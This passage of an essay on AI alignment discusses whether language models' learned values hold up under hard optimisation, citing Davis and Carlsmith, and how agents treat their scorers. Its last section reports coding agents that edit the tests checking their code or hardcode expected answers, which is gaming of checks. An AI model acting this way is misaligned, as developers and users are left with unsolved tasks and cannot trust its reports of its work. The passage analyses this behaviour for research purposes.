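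Dai also worried that an AI that maximises might defeat one that holds back. Turner expects the opposite, because a maximiser wastes effort defending its evaluator against plans that a more sensible agent would never consider. This is a good argument against searching *every* plan. It is weaker when the rival searches only somewhat more widely, since a moderate increase in search can find better plans before the evaluator's flaws dominate the choice of plan.

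### Whether a language model's concept of the good would hold up

These arguments predate language models that could discuss ethics fluently. These models seem to understand human values, which makes it more plausible that training could instil a good value directly. In *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (March 2026), Zack Davis doubts that this understanding would survive hard optimisation. The constitution describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its language model Claude to have. Claude and people may agree about what is good in the world as it is, but Davis sees little assurance that they would still agree about the results if a future Claude searched hard for improvements that seem good to it.

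As a counterpoint, Davis argues that learned representations of value can be robust enough for commercial products. Developers can train a language model on another language model's judgements instead of people's, and this sometimes works better. If language models only appeared to understand what people value, he argues, neither the model giving the judgements nor the one learning from them would have that understanding, and it is hard to see how the training could succeed.

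Both points can be true, because they concern different amounts of optimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose at first even when the proxy was badly flawed, so success with the amount of optimisation that products require is weak evidence about how a much harder search would turn out. Training on AI feedback also won't expose a misconception that the judging model and the trained model share, so someone outside the process has to notice it.

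Davis grants that human preferences might also fail under a powerful search, in which case the problem may lie with the search rather than the judge. He also explains how a model could have better moral judgement than the people it learned from. Suppose morality consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each person has a 10% chance of getting any one wrong. Only about one person in 38,000 would get everything right. If the errors are independent, the majority is nearly always right about every question, so a model that learned the majority's answers would do better than almost anyone. As with a panel of judges, this doesn't remove errors that people share. The argument also doesn't cover a 101st question that nobody has faced yet.

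A model that reasons well about ethics in words might not act on that reasoning, particularly after further training gives it new abilities. Davis therefore wants Anthropic to put more emphasis on Claude's willingness to accept correction, so that people don't have to decide now whether to trust its values permanently.

Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote the document, discusses this problem in the essay *How Human-like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?*, under the heading "Honesty and schmonesty". To borrow his word, suppose that a language model learns schmonesty, which matches honesty in familiar cases but not in some strange ones. The harm depends on how the model uses the concept. If it searched for the most schmonest statement possible, it would probably find one of the strange cases. If it writes an answer for some other purpose and uses schmonesty only to reject lies, it will seldom come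 across one.

Even so, pursuing another goal can lead a model to exploit gaps in a rule. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is misleading but passes the model's honesty check, and that these misleading answers are the most persuasive. A model that writes a single answer has a 0.1% chance of misleading its reader in this way. If it writes 1,000 answers and sends the most persuasive one that passes, the chance rises to 63%, even though the model never tried to find a flaw in its concept of honesty. How closely an AI's concept has to match the human one therefore depends partly on how hard the AI searches for options that serve its other goals.

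### Agents that study their scorers

Some current agents pay attention to how they are scored. When language models write code, they sometimes change the tests that check it, or write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Some also discuss in their written reasoning what a grader is likely to check. This behaviour is evidence against any general claim that agents have no reason to think about their evaluators. It is weaker evidence that they are grader-optimisers, since an agent may study a scorer to pass the test or because it is unsure what the task requires.

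Exploiting a test also differs from maximising a concept. To exploit a test, an agent has to work out that a scorer exists outside it and how to influence that scorer, and it may know that it hasn't done the task. An agent that makes false diamonds because they strongly activate its own diamond concept doesn't have to know about scorers or think that it is cheating. Developers can sometimes catch an agent exploiting a test by looking for signs in its reasoning that it is studying the test, but the reasoning of an agent making false diamonds might be entirely about how to make more diamonds.
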